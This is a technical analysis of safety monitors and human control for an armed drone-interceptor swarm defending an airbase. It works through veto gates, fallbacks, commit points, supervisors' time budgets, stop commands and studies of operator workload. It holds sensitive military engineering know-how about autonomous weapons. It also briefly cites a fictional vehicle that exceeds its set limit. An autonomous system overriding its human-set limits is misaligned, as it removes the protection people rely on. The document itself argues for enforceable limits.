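The researchers' remedy is to leave time for at least five messages, because the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Five messages have four gaps between them, so the time between checks can be at most

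(4 seconds − delay) / 4.

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, this allows 0.875 seconds, and checking every half second is enough. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, the drones would have to check every 0.3 seconds. (The formula printed in the paper adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which would allow slower checks on a slower network. The step before it gives the minus sign.)

A 99% chance of detection may be enough for a research flight, but it leaves 1 in 100 impending collisions undetected. The calculation also assumes that message losses are independent, which is unlikely at the airbase. A jammer that blocks the radio for 4 seconds blocks all eight messages. If that happened in 1 of 50 engagements, the chance of losing them all would be at least 2%, however often the drones transmitted. Sending more messages might even increase losses by crowding the radio channel.

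A more cautious monitor could assume that a silent neighbour might be anywhere it could have flown since its last message. At 75 m/s, the other units would have to stay out of a sphere 300 metres across after two seconds of silence. This protects against lost messages, but a jammer could then scatter the whole swarm. Sensors that detect neighbours directly would reduce the need for the radio, as long as they cover every direction.

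### A veto that the planner can't ignore

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can decide correctly and still fail to prevent a crash. The paper describes a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast against an intruding drone. Each vehicle had a monitor that read the vehicle's own sensors and could veto commands.

One version relied on the steering software to obey the veto, while the other had a separate gate that let only approved commands reach the autopilot. When the researchers replaced the steering software with a tampered copy, the drone hit a building in all ten runs without the gate and in none of the ten runs with it. With so few runs, the true failure rate with the gate could still be as high as 28%. But the difference clearly arises because tampered software can ignore a veto, while its commands still have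 to pass through the gate. The same applies to software with ordinary faults.

Borghoff and colleagues set the veto at 10 metres from an obstacle because a drone flying at 5 m/s took about 4 metres to stop. They lifted the veto only once the drone was 12 metres away, to prevent rapid switching. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an airbase interceptor that braked no harder would need about 900 metres to stop from 75 m/s, though turning away would be much quicker.

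An early version of the simulation also accidentally produced one of the airbase's main hazards, a collision between drones, with just two drones involved. The software kept assigning the task to whichever drone was nearest to the intruder, so as the intruder moved, both drones ended up pursuing it and collided. Their monitors were running but did not prevent the collision, because each checked for obstacles with a single forward-looking beam and the drones approached each other from the side, above and below. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

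In another early fault, the monitors, which rejected old sensor readings, held the whole fleet in place because a mismatch between two clocks made every reading look old. When the researchers deliberately froze the monitors' clock at a plausible time, old readings continued to look fresh. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving each monitor an independent timer. In their full design, the monitor is also a set of analogue circuits separate from the computer, but in the simulation it ran on the same machine as everything else.

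### Monitoring the group from above

Kekatos and colleagues add two higher levels of monitoring to their surveillance swarm, at the squad and mission levels, to check group requirements in flight. In one simulated case, three drones each had permission to enter a sensitive zone but together exceeded the number allowed there, and only a group-level monitor detected the problem.

The researchers tested four kinds of group violation with all messages arriving, with one message lost and with one drone silent. An ordinary central monitor wrongly gave the all-clear nine times. Their own monitor never did. It numbers the messages, so a gap shows that one is missing, and it uses an independent clock to detect when a drone has gone silent. In either case it reports "unknown". Without the numbering, it gave false all-clears when a message was lost, and without the clock, it gave them when a drone was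 silent.

The result "unknown" is accurate, but somebody still has to decide how the swarm should respond. Stopping the swarm at every "unknown" would let a jammer switch off the defence, while ignoring the result would remove the monitor's protection just when the radio fails. A reasonable compromise for the airbase would be to let units finish engagements that have already passed their own checks, but start no new ones until the reports resume.

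### A safe fallback for an armed interceptor

The methods described so far all depend on having a safe action to switch to. The Nebraska drones could stop and hover, and the search drones could land or fly home. An interceptor carrying explosives has no equally safe option when it is halfway to its target.

| Fallback | When it might work | Who is still at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The wind is within limits and the battery has charge left | People below, once the power runs out |
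| Return to base | The unit knows its position | People near the landing place |
| Fly to a cleared field and come down there | The field is within reach | Anyone who has wandered into it |
| Stop the motors | The ground below is empty | Everyone underneath |
| Complete the interception | The target is correct and the debris will fall on empty ground | People on board, if the target is a crewed aircraft, and people below |

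Civil systems sometimes stop the motors. At Docklands, a drone that crossed its boundary turned back automatically, and if it didn't get back inside, its motors shut down. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight when it leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over populated places. Both approaches depend on few people being underneath, but an airbase interceptor that has crossed its boundary may already be over houses.

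The best fallback can change within seconds. Suppose an interceptor always keeps enough battery for 20 seconds of flight. At 75 m/s, it can reach a cleared field up to 1.5 km away, or 1.2 km against a 15 m/s headwind. The monitor could end any pursuit about to take the interceptor farther than that from the field. This would apply ASTM's coverage rule to an armed drone, since the planner could not send the interceptor anywhere without a fallback.

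In the last moments of an interception, however, the interceptor may be unable to avoid a collision. If an interceptor flies at 75 m/s head-on towards an attacker flying at 51 m/s, they close the final 190 metres in 1.5 seconds. If the interceptor needs that long to get clear, the monitor can't prevent the collision after that point, and the collision is the purpose of the interception. Taken literally, the coverage rule would forbid the last 1.5 seconds of every such interception.

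The most workable answer is probably to set a *commit point* and make the monitor complete its checks before the interceptor reaches it. By then, the monitor would need to have confirmed that the engagement is authorised, the target is inside the area, no other unit is converging on it and the debris will miss the town. If any check fails or lacks data, the interceptor breaks off while it still can. After the commit point, the fallback is to complete the interception. The safety case then has to account for the fact that nothing learned in the last 1.5 seconds, such as a helicopter's identity, can change the outcome.

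Even before that point, breaking off isn't always safer, because it lets the attacker continue. The NASA work behind the standard included rules for when safety should take priority over the mission and when protecting people should take priority over saving the vehicle. These priorities usually lead to the same action for a search drone, but people can also die if an interceptor abandons its mission. The monitor can only apply a priority it has been given, so people have to set one in advance for each part of the area and each kind of fault. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but at the airbase that person would have only seconds to respond.

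Monitors can also give conflicting commands. The separation monitor might tell a unit to turn left while the boundary monitor tells it to turn right. The standard requires a clear order of priority but doesn't prescribe one, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem. In a swarm, a turn that avoids one aircraft may push the unit towards another, so engineers would have to check the chosen order of priority with groups of units as well as with pairs.

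### When every unit falls back at once

A fallback that is safe for one drone can be dangerous when 20 use it. The drones at Docklands had a command to return to the launch site, but the ATSB reports that operators preferred to use it only for single drones or small groups, because sending the whole fleet home was likely to cause multiple collisions. When the ground station lost contact with almost 400 of the drones during the accident, many were holding position, some were trying to return and others were landing where they were.

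Giacomossi and colleagues give each search drone its own height for the flight home. Spacing 20 interceptors 20 metres apart vertically would take up 380 metres, some of which might cross the helicopter route. A fixed height also protects an interceptor only once it has reached that height. Interceptors that have converged on an attacker start at similar heights, so they have to climb or descend past one another, perhaps while the radio failure that triggered the fallback still prevents them from coordinating.

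Separate holding areas might work better at first. If the permitted area is a square 4 km across, each of the 20 interceptors could have its own block about 890 metres wide. That easily fits the circle an interceptor needs when flying at 75 m/s and turning at 30 m/s², which is about 375 metres across. The interceptor could wait there for the link to return without exchanging any messages, and still be close enough to resume the defence. The flight to the block remains the dangerous part, so each interceptor might use its assigned height on the way. Blocks next to the town would need to stay empty, leaving fewer or smaller blocks for the interceptors.

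The units would also have to land before their batteries ran out. If they shared one landing place and each occupied it for 30 seconds, the last would wait 9 and a half minutes, nearly all of a ten-minute flight. The base would need several landing places, far enough apart that an explosion at one couldn't set off units at the others.

All 20 monitors run the same program, so a false alarm can affect the whole swarm too. Suppose each monitor wrongly took over once in 1,000 hours. If these errors were independent, one of the 20 interceptors would break off needlessly about every 50 hours, and the other 19 could cover the gap. If the errors came from a shared clock or map, all 20 would leave their posts together. The monitor therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed faults, and a separate, much stricter limit on false alarms that affect every unit. The base should also rehearse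 a simultaneous fallback from the worst starting position, with the units crowded around an attacker and no radio, first in simulation and then with unarmed drones.

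## Keeping human control when interception takes seconds

A monitor can enforce only the limits people have set, and during an attack they have very little time to set new ones. How much control the airbase's supervisor can keep depends on how many seconds are left after accounting for the time the sensors, software and interceptors need.

### A time budget for one supervisor

Suppose the base's radar first detects an attacker 5 km away. A propeller-driven drone at 50 m/s covers that distance in 100 seconds, and a jet-powered one at 167 m/s covers it in 30. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to look at an object and decide, there is time for 20 decisions about slow attackers or 6 about fast ones. If forty attackers arrived together, the supervisor would not have time to decide on all of them at either speed.

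The time actually available is shorter. The table assumes that the system needs 10 seconds to track and identify an object and must intercept it at least 1 km from the base to keep debris away.

| | Attacker at 50 m/s | Attacker at 167 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first detection to the base | 100 s | 30 s |
| Last kilometre, where interception is too late | −20 s | −6 s |
| Detection and identification | −10 s | −10 s |
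| Interceptor's flight of 1 km at 75 m/s | −13 s | −13 s |
| Time left for decisions | 57 s | 1 s |
| Decisions at 5 seconds each | 11 | 0 |

A faster interceptor helps a little. The Ukrainian Dancer can reach 450 km/h (125 m/s), according to its maker's announcement, *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (sUAS News, 2026). At that speed, a 1 km flight would take 8 seconds, which leaves time for one decision about a fast attacker.

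The base gains more by launching an interceptor before the supervisor has decided whether to approve the interception. The interceptor flies towards the object while the supervisor looks at it, and needs approval only at its commit point, about 1.5 seconds before impact. This leaves time for 13 decisions about slow attackers or 2 about fast ones. But more interceptors will chase objects that turn out to be harmless, and every interceptor needs somewhere safe to go if approval doesn't come.

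The supervisor also needs enough sensor information to make a decision. In the coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, radar and radio sensors detected the intruder whichever direction it came from, but the software could confirm a threat only when a camera detected it too. When the intruder came from a side the camera didn't cover, none of the 40 runs produced a confirmed threat. If the airbase's cameras can distinguish a drone from a helicopter only within 2.5 km, the supervisor has time for just 5 decisions about slow attackers or 1 about a fast one, even if recognition is instant.

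These figures apply to attackers that arrive together. If the same 40 drones came one every 15 seconds, one person could consider each one and be busy for only a third of the time. More supervisors would also help, but 40 slow attackers at once would need four people and 40 fast ones would need 20. The supervisors would also have to agree on who was considering which drone.

### Approving targets singly or in groups

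*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control that designers build in before an engagement from "finger on the button" control during it. The airbase can combine several forms of each, and these forms fail in different ways.

| Form of control | Decisions for 40 attackers | If the supervisor runs out of time | If the radio fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each target | 40 | Attackers get through | No new engagements |
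| Approve groups of eight | 5 | Attackers get through | No new engagements |
| Veto window | Up to 40 | Units engage targets that nobody has checked | The veto can't arrive |
| Pre-set limits | None during the attack | Units engage within the limits | The limits still apply |
| Change of mode | 1 | The swarm stays in the wrong mode | Units may be in different modes |
| Stop command | 1 | A mistaken engagement continues | The command can't arrive |

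The supervisor has the most control when approving each target, as with Ukraine's automated interceptor. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a trained program ranks the incoming drones by urgency, and the supervisor approves or changes the list. This saves the supervisor some time searching, but the ranking doesn't show which object might be a helicopter.

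An approval has to name one object and expire after a set time. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, an approval was valid for 15 seconds and each confirmation of a threat for 10 seconds. An interception followed in all 60 runs in which the simulated supervisor took 10 seconds or less. When the supervisor took 20 seconds, there was no interception in any of the 20 runs, because the camera had lost the intruder and the last confirmation had expired. These time limits prevent a late approval from launching an attack on an object that has since moved on, but they also limit how long a person has to decide. The simulated intruder flew at 6 m/s, covering 60 m in 10 seconds. A jet-powered attacker covers 1.7 km in that time, so the airbase would need much more recent evidence.

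One approval can also set off more missions than the supervisor intended. The two drones in the simulation collided partly because an approval stayed valid after use, so every new confirmation released another mission against the same intruder. An approval at the airbase should specify how many interceptors may act on it.

An order might also bypass the supervisor. Borghoff and colleagues sent a forged mission over the network, and the software dispatched a drone without approval because nothing checked who had sent the message. Each interceptor should therefore refuse any order without an approval it can authenticate.

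If each decision takes 5 seconds, approving forty attackers individually takes 200 seconds, while approving them in five groups of eight takes 25. Group approval is therefore feasible against slow attackers but not fast ones. It also leaves the supervisor only about 0.6 seconds per object, so they judge the formation as a whole and may not notice a helicopter flying near it.

The software also needs a record of what the supervisor approved. If the supervisor approved a list of eight tracked objects, a ninth that joins them needs a new decision, and so does any of the eight that the radar loses and finds again. If the supervisor approved a region of sky, anything that enters it becomes a possible target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, make a similar distinction for missiles. They attribute a salvo against one particular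 line of tanks to the person who fires it, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But when a missile searches a designated box for targets, they conclude that the missile chooses the target. The British air force's Brimstone missile worked this way, and it didn't meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan until the manufacturer added a way for a person to pick the target. The airbase should record group approvals as lists and treat a region as a pre-set limit.

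### When silence counts as consent

With a veto window, the software announces a target, waits a few seconds and engages unless the supervisor objects. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) calls this *management by exception* and cites research in which operators performed better with it than when they had to approve each action.

The change from approval to veto matters most when there are more targets than the supervisor can assess. Suppose the software reports 40 fast attackers at once, and the supervisor has 12 seconds to object but can assess only two of them. If each engagement needed approval, the swarm would engage those two at most, and the base would face the other 38. Under a veto, the swarm would engage the other 38 without anyone having assessed them.

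A veto window shorter than the 5 seconds needed for one assessment gives no useful control, even if the veto button works. The software can help by showing doubtful cases first, such as objects near the helicopter route or with an uncertain identity. This won't help with a helicopter that the neural network has confidently labelled as a drone, because the helicopter will be at the bottom of the list.

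### Limits that people set before the attack

Pre-set limits let people make decisions while they have time to think. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, compares these limits to the documents in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. An *advance control directive* would likewise state what a weapon may do once events move too fast for its commander. Devitt argues that training can speed up gut reactions but not careful reasoning, so the reasoning has to be done beforehand. The people responsible would rehearse with the swarm in simulation, slowing the simulation where necessary to work through each decision.

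According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, people limit where, when and for how long every existing autonomous weapon may operate, which types of target it may attack and under what conditions. SIPRI adds that armed forces control the surroundings, for example by warning civil aircraft and ships away by radio.

Limiting how long a swarm may engage by itself can greatly reduce the risk to passing aircraft. Suppose six helicopters a day fly past the airbase at random times. If the swarm has this permission all day, all six will pass while it is active. If someone has to switch the permission on and it lapses after ten minutes, the chance of a helicopter passing during that time is about 1 in 24.

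A limit on target type can reserve automatic engagement for cases that leave no time for human approval. For example, the swarm might engage without approval only objects faster than 120 m/s. Ordinary helicopters can't fly that fast, so the limit would protect them even if the network misidentified them, but it would not protect a friendly jet. Slower objects would still need approval, and there would be some time to give it. But if 40 slow attackers arrived at once, the supervisor could decide on only 13, and the commander would be under pressure to lift the limit.

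The software must also treat a limit as absolute. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that commanders should state their intent and let machines work out the details within bounds. In its fictional example, an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier has been told to ask its commander before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle can't reach the commander by radio, and it goes ahead. The commander approves afterwards, and the paper presents this as good initiative. That may well be the right choice for an ambulance, but an interceptor that made the same kind of exception could cross its boundary to save the base, so nobody could rely on the boundary to protect the town.

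Limits fail when the loaded map is wrong, when conditions change after people set the limits, or when the limits are loose to avoid weakening the defence. They also don't ensure that the units act correctly within them, so a swarm permitted twelve engagements could make twelve mistakes.

### Changing mode with the level of alert

A commander can use different forms of control in different situations. The US Navy has defended ships with the Phalanx gun since 1980. A person normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

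The time budget can help the airbase decide when to switch to automatic mode. If the interceptors are already on their way, one supervisor can handle up to 13 slow attackers or 2 fast ones, so a rule might allow automatic mode only above those numbers. With the rule written down in advance, the supervisor doesn't have to make a difficult judgement during an attack, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the switch was justified.

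Unlike a ship's gun, a swarm can be in two modes at once. If three of the 20 interceptors miss the message that ends automatic mode, they may keep choosing targets while the supervisor's screen shows that approval is required. Automatic mode should therefore expire in each unit unless the base renews it. Each unit needs a reliable timer, since a stopped clock would leave the unit in automatic mode indefinitely.

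The other danger is that the emergency mode becomes the normal one. Operators at a base attacked every night have good reasons to leave it on, and each day without an accident makes that look safer. Recording how many hours the swarm spends in each mode would show whether this is happening.

### What a stop command can still stop

A stop command takes effect only after several delays. Suppose an interceptor flying at 75 m/s is mistakenly heading for a helicopter that is approaching at 60 m/s. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to recognise the mistake and press the button, the message takes half a second to arrive, and the interceptor needs 1.5 seconds to get clear. In those 5 seconds, the gap between the two aircraft shrinks by 675 metres. If the gap is smaller than that when the mistake becomes visible, the command will come too late.

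A drone that responds immediately to a stop command still needs time and distance to stop. Saffre and colleagues calculate that a drone flying at 10 m/s with a maximum acceleration of 10 m/s² needs 1 second and 5 metres, and that halving the acceleration doubles both. By the same calculation, an interceptor flying at 75 m/s that could brake at 30 m/s² would need 2.5 seconds and 94 metres.

By the time a stop command arrives, some units will have passed their commit point. If each pursuit lasts 15 seconds, a unit spends 2 of those seconds either committed or too close to its commit point for the command to arrive in time. With all 20 interceptors in pursuit, having started at different times, an average of 2.7 would be beyond recall. This conflicts with the airbase's requirement that every unit with a link break off within 1 second of a stop command. The requirement needs an exception for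 committed units, and the supervisor's screen should show which units they are.

Lost messages are a bigger problem for a swarm than for a single drone. If each unit has a 10% chance of missing a message, the chance that all 20 receive it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If message losses are independent, repeating the command ten times within a second makes it very likely that every unit receives it. Even with 40% of messages lost, as in the Nebraska test flights, the chance that any of the 20 units would miss all ten is about 0.2%, but repetition doesn't help against jamming.

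The supervisor also needs a narrower command than "stop". If the only button halts the whole swarm, saving one helicopter means leaving the base undefended, and the supervisor may hesitate until it is too late to save the helicopter. A second command could forbid the swarm to engage one marked object while the defence continues.

### What a unit should do when it hears nothing

Designers have to choose what a drone does when jamming cuts its link to the human supervisor. If drones continue unless told to stop, an enemy can't switch off the defence by jamming it, but can prevent the supervisor from intervening. If drones stop unless told to continue, the base sends a regular signal and any drone that stops receiving it breaks off. This prevents drones from fighting for long without a link, but it lets a jammer halt the defence.

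The second rule also causes interruptions when nobody is jamming. Suppose the base sends "continue" twice a second, and the 20 units fly for ten minutes. A unit that breaks off after 2 seconds of silence has missed four signals in a row, and one that waits 5 seconds has missed ten. If losses are independent, the swarm can expect this many needless interruptions:

| Signals lost | Units break off after 2 s | Units break off after 5 s |
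|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | Almost none |
| 40% | About 370 | 1 or 2 |

The airbase's 2-second requirement is therefore practical only with a good radio link. Waiting 5 seconds makes the defence much steadier, but it lets a unit flying at 75 m/s travel 375 metres while nobody can stop it.

The best waiting time probably depends on where the unit is. Near the town and the helicopter route, where a mistake could kill bystanders, 2 seconds seems right despite the interruptions. On the far side of the base, the commander might allow 30 seconds, the time a fast attacker takes to arrive from 5 km. The defence could then keep operating through a wave that began when the jamming did, but not through one that came a minute later. If a missile battery also protects the base, the commander can set a shorter time. The choice divides the risk between the people on the base and the people around it, so the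 commander should make it openly, and the safety case should include the reasons.

### Is judgement in advance a form of control?

In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini of the US military's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. According to the Department of Defense, he added that a swarm of hundreds or thousands of drones might call for a system that acts within set parameters. People still disagree about whether setting the parameters counts as human control.

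Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, argues that people need only exercise judgement before the weapon acts. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator activates the weapon, and both are answerable for the result. Horowitz considers it unrealistic to demand more, because many conventional missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The Phalanx supports this argument, since ships have used its automatic mode for decades, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* also places control earlier, in the work of designers and of the planners who decide where a weapon may strike.

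Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw the opposite lesson from air defence. They catalogued 28 systems and studied failures in which four of them brought down civil or friendly aircraft. In their view, decades of automation have left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role, and armed forces have come to accept this as normal. For control to be real, they say, a person must understand both the situation and how the system chooses targets, and be able to question the particular choice as well as abort the attack. A commander who set limits the day before may understand how the system chooses targets without understanding the current situation or being able to question the choice. SIPRI adds that a weapon that fires whenever its sensors match a target profile removes the user's freedom not to shoot, unless a supervisor has the time and means to intervene.

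Both sides doubt that a person can do much when a system must act very quickly. An essay in War on the Rocks says that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better remedies, and that defences such as those on ships can work worse with a person in the loop. Bode and Watts also find such control meaningless, but conclude that states should limit the automation.

The disagreement over human control is smaller still for a weapon that attacks only drones. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, complains that the US directive never defines an "appropriate" level of judgement. But it accepts that exempting defences against sudden or massed attacks from senior review, as the directive does, may be legitimate. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally have a person choose each target, but they might accept a human veto instead if the weapon defends only against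 objects and its surroundings are sufficiently orderly.

The airbase swarm meets their condition about targets, but it may not meet the one about surroundings, because there is a town 5 km away and there are helicopters nearby. They also count swarming as a reason for more human control because it can make behaviour harder to predict. Horowitz similarly says autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. The record of a gun fixed to a ship, usually with open sea around it, is therefore weaker evidence for 20 interceptors moving over land.

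### A medical helicopter enters the area

Suppose 40 propeller-driven drones attack together. The commander has closed the airspace, switched the defensive swarm to automatic mode for ten minutes and forbidden it to engage anything with a valid transponder signal. A medical helicopter is collecting a casualty. Its crew hasn't heard about the closure, and its transponder has failed.

The helicopter enters the area at 60 m/s. The software labels it hostile and sends an interceptor from 1 km away, which will reach its commit point in about 6 seconds. Allowing for the radio delay, the supervisor has a little over 5 seconds to send a stop command. That is enough to assess one object, but there are 41 on the screen. A supervisor who picks one at random has a 2.4% chance of picking the helicopter.

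Someone who counts decisions made in advance as human control would say that the commander did consider helicopters when closing the airspace, requiring the transponder check, keeping the permission short and accepting the remaining risk. Those measures would protect most helicopters far better than a supervisor with 5 seconds could. A critic would reply that the commander considered helicopters only in general, and that a person who knew about this rescue flight would have spared it.

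The critic is right about this helicopter, but a veto would hardly have helped, so the supervisor's presence shouldn't count as control here. The case for advance control is convincing only for events that people foresaw, and only if they could predict what the swarm would do within its limits. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this and notes that a prior agreement may not fully explain emergent behaviour, which is a serious gap for a swarm.

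An air traffic controller might have saved the helicopter by marking a zone around it in which no unit may engage. If the hospital had called the base a minute before the helicopter arrived, the helicopter would still have been 3.6 km outside the area. The controller would then have had enough time and the right information to control this particular case. Marking such a zone requires a way to change the limits during an attack, and it works only for units with a radio link. A sensible rule would let anyone on duty tighten the limits at once but let only the commander loosen them.

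### What an assessor can check

An assessor can verify much of what "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control depends on, although no test can measure whether control has either quality. For example, the assessor can check that something outside the planning software enforces the limits. This involves replacing the planner with a version that issues commands to leave the area, exceed the permitted number of engagements and act without approval, then checking whether any of them get through. Borghoff and colleagues ran 20 simulations in which the supervisor refused permission, and none led to a mission. With 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, so the airbase would need many more runs.

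The assessor can also measure the stop time, from the press of the button until the last unit has turned away. The tests should include a crowded attack, a poor radio link and units close to their commit point. If the whole swarm meets the time limit in all of 300 tests, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stop commands would exceed it under those conditions.

Records should show who made each decision and on what evidence. In Borghoff and colleagues' system, every order can be traced back through the approval, and the person who gave it, to the original sensor readings. The record should also include the age of those readings. Their software treated a newly confirmed threat as valid for a full 10 seconds even when the camera evidence was already about 2 seconds old, and a fast attacker moves more than 300 metres in 2 seconds. For pre-set limits, the record should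 name the person who set them and the dangers they considered.

The base should also log when each object appeared on the supervisor's screen and how much time the supervisor had to act. If the log of an exercise shows that the supervisor had 5 seconds to act in only 2 of 40 engagements, the supervisor counts as a barrier against mistakes in those two at most. The safety case then needs other evidence that the remaining 38 were safe.

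## How well people supervise swarms and automatic defences

A supervisor who has five seconds to assess an object may still miss a mistake by the software, or notice it and trust the software anyway. No published study measures how often this happens with a defensive swarm. The closest evidence comes from a large US field exercise, several small experiments, and investigations of cases where air defences shot down friendly aircraft.

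### One commander and about a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground vehicles through mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team at the final exercise in November 2021. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concluded that one person can. On the main test days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. One commander directed them all using a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town.

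The commander loaded a plan the team had written beforehand, chose when to start each phase, and ordered extra tasks such as surveying a building. Software usually picked the vehicles for each task, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. When commanders couldn't rely on the software and had to pick vehicles one by one, their workload rose sharply, and one described feeling "red lined".

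The commanders hardly had to identify anything, because printed markers stood for enemies, civilians and explosive devices, and the vehicles read these with their cameras and looked up what each one meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with recognition errors might increase the workload. OFFSET didn't test anything like the supervisor's most important job at the airbase, which is telling a helicopter from an attacker.

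The commander also had help from people who watched for danger in the field, changed batteries and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. Its "swarm commander" set objectives but did not command the swarm directly.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated commanders' workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured noise. Neural networks converted these signals into scores for different kinds of effort, and a program combined them into one overall score. A commander with an overall score of 60 or more counted as overloaded.

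Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were at or above 60 and so counted as overloads. (The paper also gives 3.2%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates.) The overloads came in clusters. On the day important visitors came, one commander spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, and 16% of the estimates in that period were overloads. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the radio network kept failing. The commander said "We were flying blind" of another network problem, during which the positions on the screen were at least half a minute old.

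For the airbase, 16% is more relevant than 3.1%, because an attack would bring a rush of launches and probably jamming. A whole attack could happen during a four-minute overload.

Even the 16% figure is uncertain. The team couldn't measure visual effort because an eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so they used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter often failed, and the team replaced its bad readings with random values. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it every week. Most importantly, the study measured the commanders' workload but not how often they made wrong decisions.

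### What newer experiments add

*FleetScape* (2026) describes *fan-out*, a measure researchers sometimes use to estimate how many drones one person can manage. In its simplest form, it is the time a drone can work alone divided by the time it needs from the person. If an interceptor's pursuit lasts 15 seconds and the supervisor needs 5 seconds to check it, the fan-out is 3, far short of the airbase's 20 interceptors. The limit varies with the task, the display and how the swarm behaves.

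*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people keep track of a swarm when its size changes. 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changing the number of drones by two from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. Compared with no change, accuracy was lower after an increase of eight or more drones and higher after a decrease of that size. The paper shows accuracy only in graphs, so it gives no error rate that a safety engineer could reuse.

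The airbase's swarm would shrink gradually as interceptors destroyed themselves, but the number of attackers on the screen could jump from 0 to 40. A trial that begins with a full screen would leave out that jump, which may be the hardest moment for the operator. Hunt and colleagues also note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

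Better displays and controls may help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that people watching autonomous vehicles were more aware of the situation when they received signals through touch, and their workload didn't rise. But the participants rated their own awareness, so the result doesn't show that they would have caught more hazards.

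In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people guided a simulated swarm with a robot that worked like a sheepdog. They did better when they chose from ready-made movements than when they steered the robot by hand. A loosely connected swarm still split into smaller groups, and the researchers suggest giving users finer control for such cases. For OFFSET's commanders, too, high-level commands kept the work manageable until something failed and they suddenly had to deal with individual vehicles.

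### When a command comes too soon

A supervisor can make a swarm perform worse by correcting it before it has settled. Researchers call the benefit of waiting *neglect benevolence*. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. After each command to change direction, every robot turned to a slightly wrong heading, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' until they agreed. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, so keeping the swarm connected was important.

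Each person tried three conditions. In the second, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took another 10 seconds to come back. The third had the same delays, but the screen also predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
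| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

When there was a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. But they found the most targets with no delay, when they gave the most commands. The experiment shows that frequent commands can weaken a swarm's cohesion, though the extra control may still be worth it.

Later work is clearer about timing. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of simple mathematical models and showed how to calculate the best time to give a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to that time, and that a display showing how close the robots are to agreement can help them.

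A calculation by Saffre and colleagues shows how a swarm can be slow to settle. Two drones hover 100 metres apart and receive an order to keep 50 metres between them. They approach each other at 10 m/s and start to brake only when they are 50 metres apart. They come within 40 metres of each other, move apart again, and then swing between 40 and 60 metres. Under the same rule, two interceptors flying at 75 m/s and braking at 30 m/s² would overshoot by almost 190 metres, so they would collide. A well-designed controller would brake earlier, but a second command during the manoeuvre could still put the drones in an untested situation.

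The damage from a mistaken command also depends on how strongly the operator influences the swarm. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm that looks for the best site, as honeybees do. A simulated operator kept sending robots towards the best site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost no more than 21% of its robots when the operator's influence was weak, but at least 80% when it was strong.

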